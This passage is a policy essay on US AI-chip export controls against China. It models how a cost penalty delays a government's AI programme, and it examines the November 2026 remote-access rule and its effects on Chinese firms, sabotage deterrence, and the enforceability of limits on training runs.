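A fivefold penalty therefore causes a delay of about 1.5 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 0.9 years if it improves sixfold.

| Penalty | Delay at threefold yearly gains | At sixfold | At tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 25 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

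Threefold is the slower of the plausible rates of improvement from better algorithms and data. The rate would be sixfold if the government's computing power also doubled every year, and tenfold is the central guess for developers who are catching up. The delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so raising the penalty from 5 to 25 only doubles the delay.

The formula assumes a fixed budget. A government that can pay five times as much has no need to wait, provided the chips exist. It could also pay 2.5 times as much and wait about seven and a half months for the remaining factor of two, if algorithms improve threefold a year. The formula also assumes that the government gets every improvement as soon as anyone else does. The delay would be longer if some algorithms were kept secret or if some improvements only helped developers with many chips.

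P is the cost penalty when a capability first becomes achievable on the best hardware. Later improvements in Nvidia's chips don't change the delay for that capability, but they increase the penalty for the next one. McGuire expects the best American chips to go from about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in late 2025 to 17 times in the second half of 2027. If the cost penalty grew to match, the delay for a new capability would rise from 1.5 years to 2.6, assuming threefold gains each year.

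Finally, the formula applies only to a fixed capability. It gives the wait for a model that can break into today's poorly defended networks, but not the time a government would need to catch up with a rival that is also improving.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest American control offers a partial test of whether controls still deter or only delay. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if they know the chips will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases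 New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and those under US arms embargoes, which include China, Iran and North Korea.

The limit is a total performance score of 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s. At the utilisation and availability assumed earlier for Nvidia chips, 750 H100s would need 14 months for a 10^25 FLOP training run and almost three years for one the size of K3's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but not for a near-frontier run.

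The government could try renting just under the limit at each of ten sites. Together they could finish the 10^25 run in about six weeks if they lost no efficiency. Under the rule, "linked" data centres that share work count together towards the limit, but each operator might see only its own part of the job. Enforcement therefore depends on how well operators know their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the Bureau will presume that the chip exporter knew of a violation.

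The rule also applies to chips already installed. For example, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to start renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA. One exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that picks the next video in a feed.

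The United States now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because US officials consider diversion from those countries especially likely. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to the Bureau every month. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. TSMC responded by suspending some advanced orders and steering Chinese customers towards much older processes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

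The Bureau will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial it applied to chips for China in 2022, so its strictness is uncertain and could shift with relations between Washington and Beijing. The legal basis is also open to challenge. The Bureau used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law and doubts whether the Bureau already has all the powers it is now using.

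### Early effects on Chinese companies

Moonshot looks the most exposed, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027 if the company loses all its overseas computing, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, looked for capacity in Europe and made plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

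The rule may push Zhipu's delayed model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. That model has about 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime, the company has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. A source partly blamed the delay on something unrelated to chips, American companies' growing success at blocking distillation.

The larger companies are changing their budgets. The Straits Times reports that Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba intends to buy more from T-Head, its own chip unit, and has said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Three sources expected AI investment across Chinese cloud companies to slow. The rule seems to have deterred some spending by firms, though a government with a military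 purpose might not react the same way.

The delay formula gives results of about the right size. ChinaTalk estimates that losing all their rented chips would leave Chinese companies with two-thirds of the computing they can use to train their most advanced models. That is a penalty of 1.5, which the formula converts to a delay of three months at sixfold gains or four and a half months at threefold gains. If Moonshot lost half its computing, the formula would give a delay of five to eight months, and the source's estimate is that K4 would be about six months late. This agreement only weakly supports the formula, because the K4 estimate is a forecast and the loss of half is a guess.

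A few weeks of evidence is too little to judge how well the rule works. Existing contracts can run until February without a licence, and any model released this winter was mostly trained before the rule. Nvidia has also acted on its own, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. It has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Most of the reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to exaggerate or understate the damage.

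Chinese companies are also looking for ways round the rule. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders consider this risky and doubt that such firms can find large enough clusters.

Much of the turn to Huawei began before November. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent that year. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June, Chinese technology executives said they spent 30 percent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products and expected to spend 46 percent over the next 12 months. Beijing had told companies to find alternatives to Nvidia, so the rule sped up a shift that was already happening for other reasons.

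Analysts on both sides expect the controls to work for the next year or so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap between Chinese and American models would widen in the near term, but that Chinese developers would become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang conceded in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the gap "could persist for quite some time".

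### Do controls speed up their own replacement?

McGuire makes the fullest case for the controls. He argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the only large American advantage. Production estimates from Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress support him. McGuire also calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. That still looks right, because Epoch expects Huawei to make the equivalent of only about one million H100s in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory.

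Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, takes the opposite view in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*. He argues that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI" and that China can lower the cost in other ways, including better software, cheap engineers and clever packaging. He expects Beijing to pay any remaining extra cost for military uses. He also says many applications, such as face recognition and logistics, need only simple models that run on Chinese chips.

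Kumar cites Huawei's largest systems, which he says are more powerful than any single Nvidia system. McGuire replies that Huawei can't make many of them. Even on aggressive assumptions, he expects it to build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks. This is a good argument that China as a whole can't match the United States, but it doesn't show that Beijing couldn't run a single project, since a programme the size of K3's would need only about six of those 600 systems.

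Kumar's prediction that the best models were reaching a plateau now looks wrong. Four months after that prediction, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no earlier model had managed.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It argues, however, that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smugglers weaken enforcement, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and countries benefit from spreading AI through the economy as well as from having the best model. The point about algorithms is sound for reaching a fixed level of capability, and the delay formula relies on it, but it is weaker for a race to build the best model. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, so its success does not show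 what China could do without them.

Nvidia argues that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure that had led Beijing to invest aggressively in a supply chain free of foreign companies, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. A year later he put it at zero. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*, he adds that if American companies retreat, others will set the technical standards that developers worldwide follow. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but its argument could still be right.

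Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would replace Nvidia anyway. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a congressional commission on China, says Chinese leaders have decided that they cannot depend on technology from democracies. Beijing's refusal to admit H200s that Washington was willing to sell fits this view. It also fits Nvidia's view, because Beijing could have learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Huang's lobbying contributed too, since Beijing could hear him telling Washington that sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

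Whether the controls deter or only delay depends on how much they speed up the growth of Chinese chip production. Suppose that without them China would import five times as much computing power as it makes, and that both amounts would grow by 30 percent a year. Now suppose the controls stop all imports but raise the growth of domestic production to 60 percent a year. China would have less computing power than it would have had without them for almost nine years. If domestic production doubled every year instead, China would catch up to that level in just over four years.

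Nobody has measured this effect, and the numbers in the example are invented. But the example shows that both sides can be right about the direction, because controls can cause a shortage now and a stronger Chinese industry later. Restrictions on equipment make the wait longer by limiting what the extra investment can buy. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says domestic chips are progressing very fast. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, says pressure could bring self-sufficiency forward but expects it to "take a while".

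### What cheap hardware does to each control

| Control | Effect of cheaper or weaker hardware | What the control can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A state project can use more of the weaker chips | Raise costs, and limit how many projects and users China can supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | Weaker chips need more memory for the same work | Limit the output of Chinese training chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | None directly, since the factories that make the weaker chips need it too | Limit Chinese output until China makes its own tools |
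| Rented computing | Domestic chips can replace it, but slowly | Take away large clusters within months |
| Consumer GPUs | The cards are themselves the cheap substitute | Make bulk buying slower and more expensive |
| Location checks | They do not cover Chinese chips or most older ones | Expose smuggling of new American chips |

Controls on finished chips lose the most effectiveness when substitutes are available, because the government can make up for worse chips by using more of them. Controls on memory and equipment limit how many it can get. Huawei's chips also need more memory than Nvidia's for the same computing power, so a memory shortage hurts a country with weak chips more than one with good ones. Huawei's 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, partly avoids this problem, as do gaming cards.

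Gaming cards are hard to control without annoying millions of ordinary buyers. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia complained that it covered technology "already in gaming PCs worldwide", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*. The complaint was self-interested, but stricter rules on gaming cards would bring little benefit. The cards are poor at training large models, and just 38 of them can hold a good downloaded model.

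Location checks are meant to catch chips that smugglers move after a lawful sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed its own tracking technology, according to Hindustan Times. A determined government's engineers may defeat software checks, since they can keep a chip off the internet or alter its software. However, a chip that stops reporting is a warning sign.

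If the United States could stop all remote access and smuggling, China would keep about 55 percent of its computing power, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. A project that uses a constant share of the national total would have its computing power cut by a factor of 1.8, which would delay it by four to six and a half months. The effect would be smaller at first, because smuggled chips already in China would keep working. Even perfect enforcement would therefore delay a fixed capability by months rather than years, unless Chinese chip production also stalled.

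### Threats of sabotage

A rival could also try to deter a programme by threatening to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. They argue that any state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres.

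Such a threat works only if the government believes the attack is likely enough to succeed. Let p be the chance that rivals find and wreck the programme. The government then has reason to continue if

(1 − p) × V > cost

If a programme costs $3.9 billion and the capability is worth $10 billion to the government building it, the probability that rivals find and destroy the programme (p) has to exceed 61 percent to deter that government. If the capability is worth $50 billion, p has to exceed 92 percent. Rivals can attack only the programmes they find, so even if every attack succeeded, they would need to detect more than nine out of ten such programmes. This calculation leaves out other punishments, such as sanctions, which would make deterrence easier. It also leaves out the risk that attacking a nuclear power would start a war, which makes the threat of attack harder to believe.

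Cheap hardware draws more power, which makes a programme easier to detect, but spreading the chips over many sites makes detection harder. It also helps the programme survive an attack. If each site holds a complete copy of the model, the programme could continue from any surviving site.

The US and Israel have already physically attacked AI infrastructure in Iran. If Iranian officials are right that they can restore the national AI platform, the attacks delayed the programme without ending it. To end it, an attacker would also have to find each replacement.

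### Limits on training

Governments could instead agree not to train models above a certain size. Chatham House proposes computing thresholds alongside limits on who can query powerful models and checks on cloud customers. Unlike export controls, a training limit would also restrict American developers. China might have more reason to accept such a limit, since it would no longer have to fear falling behind while it complied.

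Inspectors would still have to find anyone who cheated, which gets harder as training becomes more efficient. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 44,000 RTX 5090s, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same capability would need only 10^24 FLOP after about two years. That would take 4,400 cards and 4 megawatts, or about 1,100 cards if the run lasted a year.

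A limit that stayed at 10^25 FLOP would by then allow models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop. Lowering it to 10^24 would keep the same capability off limits, but inspectors would have to look for clusters a tenth of the size. At some point the illegal clusters would be no larger than those that universities and hospitals use for ordinary work. Barnett's proposed limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters would help until developers could fit the same capability into a much smaller model, because a large model needs a lot of memory even when training it takes less computation.
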